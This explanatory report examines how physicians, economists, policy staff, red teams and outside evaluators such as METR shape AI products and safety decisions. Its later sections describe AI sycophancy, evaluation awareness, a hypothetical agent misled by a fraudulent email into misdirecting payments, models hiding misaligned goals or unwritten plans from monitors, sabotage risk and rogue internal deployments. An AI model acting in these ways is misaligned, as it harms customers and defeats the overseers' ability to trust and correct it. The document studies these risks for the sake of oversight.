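| No criteria, only a request to rate the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Criteria written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a language model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |

Specific criteria raised the score by 8 to 12 percentage points, whether physicians or a language model wrote them. The model's criteria did about as well as the physicians' when it was given a reference answer as a substitute for expert guidance, and about four points worse without one. Expert knowledge therefore helped, but a company might get much of the benefit from good reference answers without having physicians write criteria.

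This result counts against one common use of experts, but not necessarily against co-design. The physicians in the experiment supplied criteria for conversations that other people had chosen, and had no chance to question the system's purpose or propose a different one. They also wrote the final test, so every copy of the model was judged by a standard that physicians had set.

Expert corrections can be cheap. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 drafted scoring criteria for 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, and 111 physicians corrected the drafts. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173. A small model trained on the result improved from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard part of HealthBench, though this gain came from the drafts and the corrections together.

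In the same project, physicians picked the same answer as the original users in only 60% to 64% of the pairs. But the three physicians who judged each pair all agreed in just 55% of cases, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. A company that trains a model on a doctor's preferences instead of users' will therefore get a different model, and its choice of doctor will also change the model somewhat. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that exactly two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion in 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements in HealthBench are ties, which the benchmark can't settle.

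OpenAI followed up in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests help for clinicians. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the product ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it, while physicians' answers scored 43.7. The underlying model is the same, so a better model can't explain the 11-point gain, but the comparison doesn't show whether clinicians or engineers thought of the features that helped. The Decoder also asked how much of the gain came from the way the test was built (*OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI both built the test and scored its own models on it (Becker's, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*).

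High scores on the test also don't guarantee healthier patients. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the test's criteria with official guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. The physicians had mostly written down accepted practice, but whether a system that follows it helps patients would have to be tested in a clinic.

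### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult, a program in Penda's electronic records, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work during a visit, but the officers still make every decision. A green tick means the program found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice, and a red alert means the officer must read a warning before continuing.

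Of the three health cases, clinicians had the most authority in this one, where they owned part of the plan on the scale of authority. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that Penda's clinical quality team wrote the tool's specifications and acceptance conditions, then tested and attacked it with the IT staff. Penda's own leaders decided when to launch.

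An earlier version, from February 2024, ran only when officers clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version, from January 2025, therefore runs automatically. The team first thought of checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about taking it back. The tool now runs whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record.

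Clinicians also set the alert thresholds. They wanted a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, because a diagnosis without them is unsafe. But alerts about gaps in the patient's history came so often that acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so the team relaxed that rule. After the launch, staff who watched officers at every clinic found that the tool was too slow in real use, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

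Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14.

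OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, but the raters did not know which group each patient was in, which limits any bias from OpenAI's involvement. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only records, not patients. AI Consult encourages officers to write longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better note-taking. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

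Random assignment makes it possible to distinguish the effect of AI Consult from differences in the officers' ability. It doesn't show whether co-design helped, because nobody compared AI Consult with a tool built by engineers alone, which might have worked just as well or gone unused.

The study offers some evidence that the way the tool was rolled out mattered. In February, officers had training but little further encouragement, and those with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In March, Penda began coaching them, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told officers how often they ignored red alerts compared with their peers. The reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, but stayed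 at about 40% among the rest.

Coaching probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the gain came from it. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the gain did not come from a better model. But during February the team made the tool faster and rewrote its instructions, and the officers gained a month's practice. The error ranges for the two periods also overlap.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool helped patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for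 differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest benefit.

Six independent Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes, and the Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in the trial, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. The panel again found better records, with 74% higher odds that an officer using AI Consult had recorded an appropriate diagnosis. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice in full in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%.

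The trial may have understated the tool's effect for two reasons. Unlike the March campaign, it used no special incentives to make officers heed the alerts. It also began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably used it before. Korom and colleagues had found that officers learned to avoid common mistakes even before an alert appeared. But better records may also do little for patients who mostly recover anyway.

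Penda changed its expectations before the trial. After the first study, Korom told TIME that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care". Penda's clinicians clearly shaped the product and how officers used it. There is good evidence that the product reduces recorded errors, but none yet that it improves patients' health.

### How to test co-design itself

A proper test would vary only when the experts join. A large company could match 40 projects in 20 pairs by size, risk and deadline, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets a clinician for 200 hours spread over the whole project, starting in the first week. The other team would get 200 hours from an equally experienced clinician in the last month. The hours must be equal because otherwise any difference in results could come from the amount of expert time rather than its timing. Both teams would use the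 same base model and have the same computing budget and help with the rollout.

Before the projects start, the company would choose the main outcome to measure, such as the share of serious errors in realistic use. Clinicians who had worked with neither team would then rate the products without knowing which team had made each one. They should also write the test cases, to avoid the blind spots of a team's own clinician.

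The number of projects matters more than the number of replies the clinicians rate. Let σ be the standard deviation of error rates between teams and δ the difference the company wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

teams. If error rates vary between teams with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and early involvement lowers them by 5 points, n is about 40, or 80 teams in all. Good matching could remove half of the random variation and reduce this to 20 pairs. Rating another 10,000 replies from each product would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between teams.

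The company must also count the projects that never launch. A clinician who joins early may persuade a team to abandon a harmful idea, which is one of the main arguments for involving clinicians from the start, and a comparison of only finished products would miss that benefit. A log of each objection, who ruled on it and what changed would show whether the clinicians had influence. It should also record delays and costs, since an early expert who prevents a few errors but doubles the development time may not be worth it. A third group of teams could work from criteria written by a language model with good reference answers, because the results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this cheaper option is a serious alternative.

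Few companies have 40 comparable projects, and staff who move between teams would carry the clinicians' advice with them. Penda could run a smaller experiment using the "shadow mode" it has already built into AI Consult, which checks a visit and records alerts without showing them to the officer. It could run two versions of AI Consult on the same visits with the same model, one with thresholds chosen by its clinicians and one with thresholds chosen by engineers alone. Independent physicians could judge which version caught more real errors with fewer false alarms. To learn whether officers would act on the better alerts, Penda would have to show officers the alerts and randomly assign each officer to one of the versions.

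## Economists and policy specialists inside AI companies

AI companies employ economists and policy specialists partly to look for effects such as junior lawyers losing their jobs to a model, or poorer schools being unable to afford one. A physician can judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe by reading it, but these effects appear only across millions of conversations, often years later. The specialists have published a great deal, but it is much harder to find a model or product that changed because of their work.

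### What they can change early

Like the physician on the message sorter, an economist who joins early can change what the engineers measure. Suppose a company wants its model to save lawyers time on a contract review that takes seven hours. The model produces an acceptable draft 40% of the time, and the lawyer needs an hour to check each draft. If the draft is bad, the lawyer does the whole job without it. The expected time is

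r + (1 − w) × H = 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.2 hours,

where r is the time to check a draft, w the share of acceptable drafts and H the time the job takes without AI. If checking takes three hours instead of one, the expected time is 7.2 hours and the model wastes the lawyer's time, although its drafts are no worse. The model helps only when r is less than w × H. An economist would therefore ask for drafts that are easy to check, which a quality score alone would never suggest. The problem is real at Anthropic, where Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

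Economists can also identify the incentives a pricing plan creates. A company that sells subscriptions loses nothing when a user gets an answer in two minutes and leaves, but one that sells advertising earns more when people stay. If its team tunes the chatbot to keep them talking, the team may end up rewarding flattery. Economists can raise this problem more easily while the company is choosing how to make money than after it has signed up advertisers.

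Policy specialists turn laws and social aims into instructions that engineers can follow. Suppose a letting agency wants an assistant that ranks applicants for flats, in a country where landlords may not turn away families with children. The specialist can write a behaviour rule (the model won't rank people by family status), a product limit (the form doesn't ask about children) and a launch condition (the ranking changes in fewer than 10 of 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether they mention children). Some problems need only a short conversation. Kathy Pham, a computer scientist who advises Mozilla, gives the example of an engineer who asks a colleague whether a model should allow only two values for gender.

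Some government teams already work this way. Route Fifty's *5 reasons delivery teams should include policy experts*, a commentary by two employees of Nava, describes policy experts who tell engineers which steps the law requires and which are only habit. When the US tax authority issued new guidance on paid family and medical leave, such an expert could give the engineers worked calculations and the designers short descriptions of what users need. In Britain, Public Policy Design's *Do you need multidisciplinary policy design?* (2021) describes civil service teams that agree on the outcome they want before anyone decides to build a website. Both articles are practitioners' arguments for their own way of working and give no measured results. The comparison is also limited because a government expert can point to a statute that binds the whole team, whereas many rules in an AI company are the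 company's own, and the managers who adopted them can drop them.

### GDPval and OpenAI's economists

OpenAI let professionals from many fields decide what GDPval, a test of its models, should contain. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Other people then reviewed each task at least three times. To score a model, experts in the same occupation compare its work with the professional's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

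The professionals decided what a realistic task looks like, while OpenAI chose the occupations and decided how to use the scores. This gave the professionals about as much say as the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, appears in the paper's acknowledgments but not in its author list, which suggests that the company's economists advised on the project but did not lead it.

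The graders' comments led to one small improvement, made in an experiment rather than in ChatGPT itself. Graders had often rejected GPT-5's work because of its formatting, so the researchers wrote instructions that told the model to convert its files into images and inspect them. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also let the model produce four versions and keep the best, so the comments may not explain all of the improvement.

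It is less clear whether GDPval changed what OpenAI trains. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that it had designed the model to create more economic value, and it named spreadsheets and presentations among the improvements. It reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. One would expect such a jump if engineers had been working to raise GDPval scores. But business customers were also asking for better spreadsheets, and OpenAI might have trained the same model without GDPval.

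If engineers build models to score well on GDPval, its gaps matter. It leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or on talking to colleagues. It also gives the model all the background it needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse with less background. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the tasks take experts seven hours on average, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks, with a median of four hours, and covers 36 more occupations.

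OpenAI's Economic Research team writes in *The “How” and “Why”* that it spends most of its time on reports, papers and data, and that its role is to "proactively measure and inform". In October 2026 it released *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, which gives figures on 165 kinds of work that people do with ChatGPT in nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's job advertisement *Economist* asks for findings that the company can apply in "policy, product, and our organization", so the job is at least partly meant to influence products. There is no public example of a product that changed because of the team's work.

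### Anthropic's economists and social scientists

Anthropic's main economic publication is the Economic Index. According to Anthropic, it tracks how people use Claude in every US state and hundreds of occupations, and whether they work alongside it or hand tasks over to it. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, once messaged the company's Societal Impacts team to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. This suggests that the team had a lot of freedom but was somewhat removed from senior leadership.

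The economists have since made the Index more detailed. In January 2026 Anthropic added estimates of how complex the tasks are, how much autonomy users give Claude and how often Claude succeeds. In April it began a survey, because conversations don't show what happens to people's jobs afterwards. Anthropic's *Economics* says the Economics team aims to help policymakers and the public prepare. No public account links a change in Claude to the Index.

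Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has more results to show. It had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 when Field interviewed them in late 2025. Their main tool, Clio, sorts conversations into topics while protecting users' privacy. Two of the researchers used it with the safeguards team to look for misuse, and found a network of bots writing spam with free accounts, which the company's automated filters had missed. Anthropic then strengthened its detection of coordinated misuse and made Clio part of its regular safety monitoring. This account comes from the team itself and doesn't include who approved the changes.

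Most members still wanted Anthropic to use their research more in Claude and in products such as Claude Code. Their leader, Deep Ganguli, often discussed how to do this in his monthly meetings with the chief science officer. On the scale of authority, the team ranks as "consulted". It could reach senior managers, but Field doesn't describe it as having a right to a written answer or any power over a release.

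In April 2026 Anthropic published *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, an example of the influence the team had wanted. Researchers took a million conversations, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise) in 9% of these. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38%. The rate for relationships was 25%, but they came up so much more often that they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations, and the researchers chose to work on that topic.

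They found that users argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% in other areas, and that Claude was more likely to give in under pressure. So they built artificial training scenarios based on common forms of pressure, such as large amounts of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In tests on relationship questions, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

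This is the best-documented case at either company, because the findings led to changes in the training data as well as a report. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and doesn't claim to know how much the new data contributed. It also had other reasons to work on sycophancy, since it already measured the problem and OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of ChatGPT a year earlier. The researchers' own contribution was probably choosing relationships as the target and designing the scenarios.

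On March 11, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Anthropic combined Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of its models, into a new Anthropic Institute. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and is led by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic announced that one early hire, the economist Zoë Hitzig, would connect the economics work to model training and development. Her role addresses the gap that the Societal Impacts team had described to Field, but there is no public example yet of a training decision that came out of it.

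Anthropic (2026) wrote in its research agenda that May that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Its example from economics was the decision to publish data through the Index, which is not a product change. Its other example was analysis of cyber threats, which has affected how the company releases technology. Anthropic also asks in the agenda whether AI companies could control how fast AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to moderate inflation. If they could, this might affect both the roadmap and sales, but it is still only a research question.

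Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic announced that the trust's newest member is Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke has a formal role in the company's governance, which the staff economists don't have.

According to Field, rivals have no direct equivalent of the Societal Impacts team. Google DeepMind and Microsoft also employ economists and social scientists, but no public account links their work to a change in a model in as much detail as the sycophancy study does.

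### Who writes a model's rules

Anthropic has a set of written principles for Claude, which it calls a constitution. During training, a copy of Claude uses these principles to grade answers, so the people who write them have more influence on the model than people who comment on its behaviour afterwards.

In 2023 Anthropic tried involving the public in this. Saffron Huang and a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, approached the company, and together they asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to discuss and set rules for a chatbot. Field reports that Anthropic compared the results with its own constitution and made some changes. The company decided which of the public's recommended rules to adopt. Field doesn't list the changes, so this account doesn't show whether Claude behaved differently. Huang later joined the Societal Impacts team.

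Staff with "policy" in their job titles don't necessarily write such rules. Anthropic's Public Policy team works on subjects such as export controls and energy prices, on which the company already has positions, and it focuses more on influencing governments than on influencing Claude. Hitzig, by contrast, was a researcher at OpenAI before she moved to Anthropic, and spent two years at OpenAI guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

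Hitzig resigned in February 2026, on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* that she did not oppose all advertising but warned that the company risked repeating Facebook's mistakes. Her work on pricing evidently gave her no veto over how OpenAI makes money. Her resignation doesn't show what advice she had given or how seriously managers took it.

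### Research and advocacy

In December 2025 Wired reported that some economists had left OpenAI because they thought their team's research was turning into advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous analysis of both disruption and benefits. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier dispute over research, in which chief executive Sam Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised OpenAI. This happened before the board briefly removed Altman in 2023.

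OpenAI's publications do not settle the matter. In GDPval's first results, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked first, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professionals'. Publishing that result counts in OpenAI's favour, though a low score does a company less damage than evidence that its products destroy jobs. According to Morningstar, OpenAI's economists estimated in April 2026 that 18% of US jobs were at relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term. The analysis in OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* may be sound, but the foreword promotes the company's policy proposals and presents more advanced models as part of the answer.

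Anthropic has the same conflict of interest. Its Societal Impacts researchers need the company's approval for their work, though Ganguli told Field that the leadership had always supported the team in four years. The company does publish uncomfortable findings. Wilmers and colleagues reported that junior posts make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and the company's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* includes cases in which knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer.

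But bad news about jobs isn't clearly against Anthropic's interests. The company says publicly that extremely powerful AI will arrive sooner than many people think, and evidence of disruption supports that message. Alarming results are therefore weak evidence that its economists are independent, just as mild results are weak evidence that OpenAI's economists lack independence. Economists at Google or Microsoft are in a similar position, since their employers also sell the technology they study.

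In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic commits $200 million to outside research, including studies of policy measures it had proposed a month earlier. Universities and other institutions will run the studies and may find that the measures fail. One suggested topic is a field experiment comparing workplace AI systems designed with workers to systems imposed from above, which is close to the test that co-design still lacks.

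Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps that could make their research more credible. Anthropic keeps Public Policy separate from the Institute and has run a pilot that gave outsiders summary data on how people use Claude, according to its *Societal Impacts*. OpenAI supports outside researchers and brings in university economists part-time. Some of its staff also publish essays as their own views, as Asirvatham and Mokski do in *The future of the firm*. A written right to publish after a fixed period, with the company able to remove only private data and trade secrets, would better protect an economist with an unwelcome finding. Outsiders would also need enough data to repeat the analysis, and the companies currently decide what data outsiders can see.

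## How an internal red team works and what gives it influence

A red team starts with an advantage over the economists because it can demonstrate a flaw and let people see it for themselves. But the demonstration changes nothing until the company fixes, restricts or delays the system, and the finding can get lost at any step before then.

A hypothetical company plans to sell an AI agent that reads a firm's email and pays its bills. Nobody knows that when a fraudulent email says a supplier has a new bank account, the agent sends the next payment there in 1.5% of cases. The launch is six weeks away, and the internal red team has three weeks to test the agent.

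### From scope to decision

A red team's work begins with a scope, which lists what the team may attack. If the scope covers only harmful answers, nobody will test payments. A head of product may draft it because they know the system best, but they also lose the most from a delay. The team should therefore be able to add items, and the company should record anything it removes.

The team then needs access to the version that customers will get, running with the same email and payment software, because an earlier version might not have the same flaws. The team also learns more if it can test the model without its outside filters and question the people who trained it, who may already have noticed odd behaviour.

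Outsiders have more trouble getting such access and can't easily tell what is missing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, therefore asks companies to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list METR gave Anthropic. Two of the assumptions were that the model had no abilities METR's access could not reach, and that nobody had trained it in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous tasks. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published the review, and found no substantial inconsistency.

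Time matters because many failures are rare. If each attempt exposes a flaw with probability r, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r, the chance that a single attempt produces the fraudulent payment, is 1.5%, the team has a 53% chance of seeing the payment at least once in 50 attempts and a 95% chance in 200. A team that spends two of its three weeks waiting for working accounts may have time for only 50 attempts.

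Testers can also miss a failure that occurs during a test. An automated test that checks only whether the assistant finished the task will count the fraudulent payment as a success. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use.

Suppose a tester spots the payment in the logs. The team has to rate its severity, and the rating may decide who reads about it. The head of product says the assistant resists the fraud more than 98% of the time. The team replies that customers will receive about 2,000 such emails a month, so they would make 30 wrong payments and lose $1.2 million at $40,000 each. Both sides are describing the same result. A rating is harder to argue down if the company adopted a written severity scale before the tests.

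The finding can get lost again in the report if executives see only a slide that reads "no critical issues open". The teams also disagree about who should fix the flaw. The payments engineers think the model should learn to distrust such emails, while the people who train the model think the payment software should ask customers to confirm a new account. Either fix might work, but the flaw will probably still be there at launch unless one named person has to deliver one of them by a fixed date.

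When the owner reports a repair, the red team attacks the assistant again. Fifty attempts without a failure are weak evidence that the repair worked, since an unrepaired assistant would pass that retest 47% of the time, compared with about 5% for a retest of 200 attempts. The team should also vary the emails, in case the engineers have taught the assistant to reject only the one in the report.

Finally, someone decides whether to launch. An executive may reasonably accept a remaining flaw, for instance if the first ten customers agree to confirm every new account by telephone. If the executive has to sign a statement of the risk and the reasons for accepting it, the red team at least gets a written answer. Otherwise the product may launch without anyone having made a decision.

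The losses compound at each stage. If scope, access, time and testing each leave 88% of serious flaws within the team's reach, the team finds 0.88⁴, or about 60%, of them. If the rating, report, owner, retest and decision each preserve 79% of those findings, the company acts on about 31% of what the team found, which is 18% of all the serious flaws. Raising each of those 79% rates to 98% would lead the company to act on 54% of the flaws, without any improvement in testing.

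### Before the launch or on the roadmap

Three weeks before the launch, the red team can ask for a confirmation screen, a smaller launch or a delay. It can't realistically ask for a differently trained model, because training would take three months and the computing power is already assigned to the next project.

A team that takes part in planning would see the assistant nine months earlier, when it is still a roadmap item that reads "pays bills without supervision". The team could require the payment feature to be dropped from the launch unless its safeguard passes the team's test by month six. The rest of the product could still launch on time, which makes the rule easier to enforce. The team could also claim 3% of the computing power for post-training, so that a repair would not depend on another team giving up its chips. Alternatively, it could block the riskiest part of the plan by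 letting the assistant prepare payments but never change an account number.

A safeguard deadline also shifts the burden of persuasion from the red team to the payments engineers, who must convince executives to launch without a working safeguard. If there were no deadline, the red team would have to convince executives to hold back a finished product.

Authority over the roadmap has drawbacks. Nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a model that doesn't exist yet, so the team has to argue from forecasts and will raise more false alarms. If some members help design the payment check, others should test it, for the same reason that the message sorter needed a second clinician.

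Another reason to involve the red team before launch is that AI companies let their own staff use new models before selling them, including for work on later models. A team that waits for the public launch would miss this period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security measures.

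Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process before internal deployment. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses its frontier models to train later ones, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Such a wait builds time for testing into the development schedule. Whether it gives a red team influence depends on what happens if the team finds a problem near the end of the two weeks.

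### Three internal teams

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, tested language models and the assistants and other applications that Microsoft builds around them. The team found that simple attacks often succeed where one might expect to need advanced mathematics. In one application, the flaw was an outdated video-processing component, a conventional security problem that testing the model alone would have missed.

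Microsoft's red team repeatedly attacked the company's small Phi-3 models, and after each round the developers retrained the models on what the team had found. The testers could therefore affect training as well as filters. In April 2025 Microsoft released a preview of an automated testing agent that uses the team's software, so that customers can run routine attacks themselves. The agent may free specialists for less routine work, but only if product teams don't treat a passed automated test as a substitute for specialist testing.

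Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what the company's newest models could do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It focuses more on measuring dangerous abilities than on finding product faults, so its findings are mainly useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The team is now part of the Anthropic Institute, whose analysis of cyber threats has affected releases. The people who decide on releases therefore use such findings, but it isn't clear whether the team could require them to.

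Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, such as ways that the claim "this model is unlikely to sabotage our research" could be false even if all the tests went well. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR reviewed the report separately.

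Reviewers in both reviews accepted the risk estimate but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. According to Bowman and colleagues, the work led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially. It also supported changes to training that make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches an answer. The report's main authors did not endorse every objection and published before settling all the disagreements.

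Anthropic had already released Opus 4 when the review began, so the reviewers could not affect that launch. They did influence how Anthropic trains later models, and thus its roadmap, without having formal authority over it. But Anthropic credits the changes to the drafting as well as to both reviews, and researchers elsewhere were also worried about unfaithful reasoning, so the stress-testers' own share of the influence is unknown.

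At least one of the reviewers, Hubinger, seems willing to embarrass the company. In September 2026 Hubinger publicly agreed with a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in protest, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

### Where METR found the evidence weaker than the conclusion

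In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has mostly accepted the conclusions but disputed parts of the evidence. The 2025 review includes an unusually clear case of influence, concerning the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

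In its checklist answers, Anthropic at first indicated that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Given this sequence, METR's question almost certainly prompted the correction, although an internal reviewer might have asked the same question later.

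Over several rounds of revision, METR's significant objections fell from six to three and its minor ones from 17 to 9. One remaining objection was that the model might hide misaligned goals without needing to reason about them in writing. Another was that Anthropic had been too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its tests. METR accepted that the risk was low partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that becomes weaker with each new model.

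METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant issues in the report's reasoning and was uncertain about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

One weak point was that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this possible within three months, even with better supporting software. But three had originally called it likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR noted that being singled out may have put pressure on them, and recommended tests that could set a firm upper limit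 on the model's abilities.

METR also learned privately that Anthropic's experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model, so the argument was a weaker case for release than METR's overall verdict suggests.

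METR sent Anthropic its first review on February 25, 2026, and received a revised report on March 3. It then dropped two significant and six minor objections. This resembles a red team's retest of the office assistant, except that the red team attacks a repaired product, while METR reads a new document about the same model. Anthropic can answer an objection by adding evidence, or by narrowing or removing a claim. A drop in the number of objections therefore shows that the report's argument has improved, but not necessarily that the model is safer.

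By the autumn METR had much more information. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which checked the conclusions in Anthropic's August report about AI speeding up the company's own research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

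Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company meets this threshold when its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

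In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

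*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's own estimate as also about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2 are the same result for practical purposes. Yet the wording used indicated that Anthropic was below its threshold, while the alternative would have indicated that it might have reached it. As with the slide about the office assistant, the finding was present in the measurement but lost in the summary. Only someone with access to the private report could have noticed.

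### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access has grown in just over a year, although not in a straight line.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
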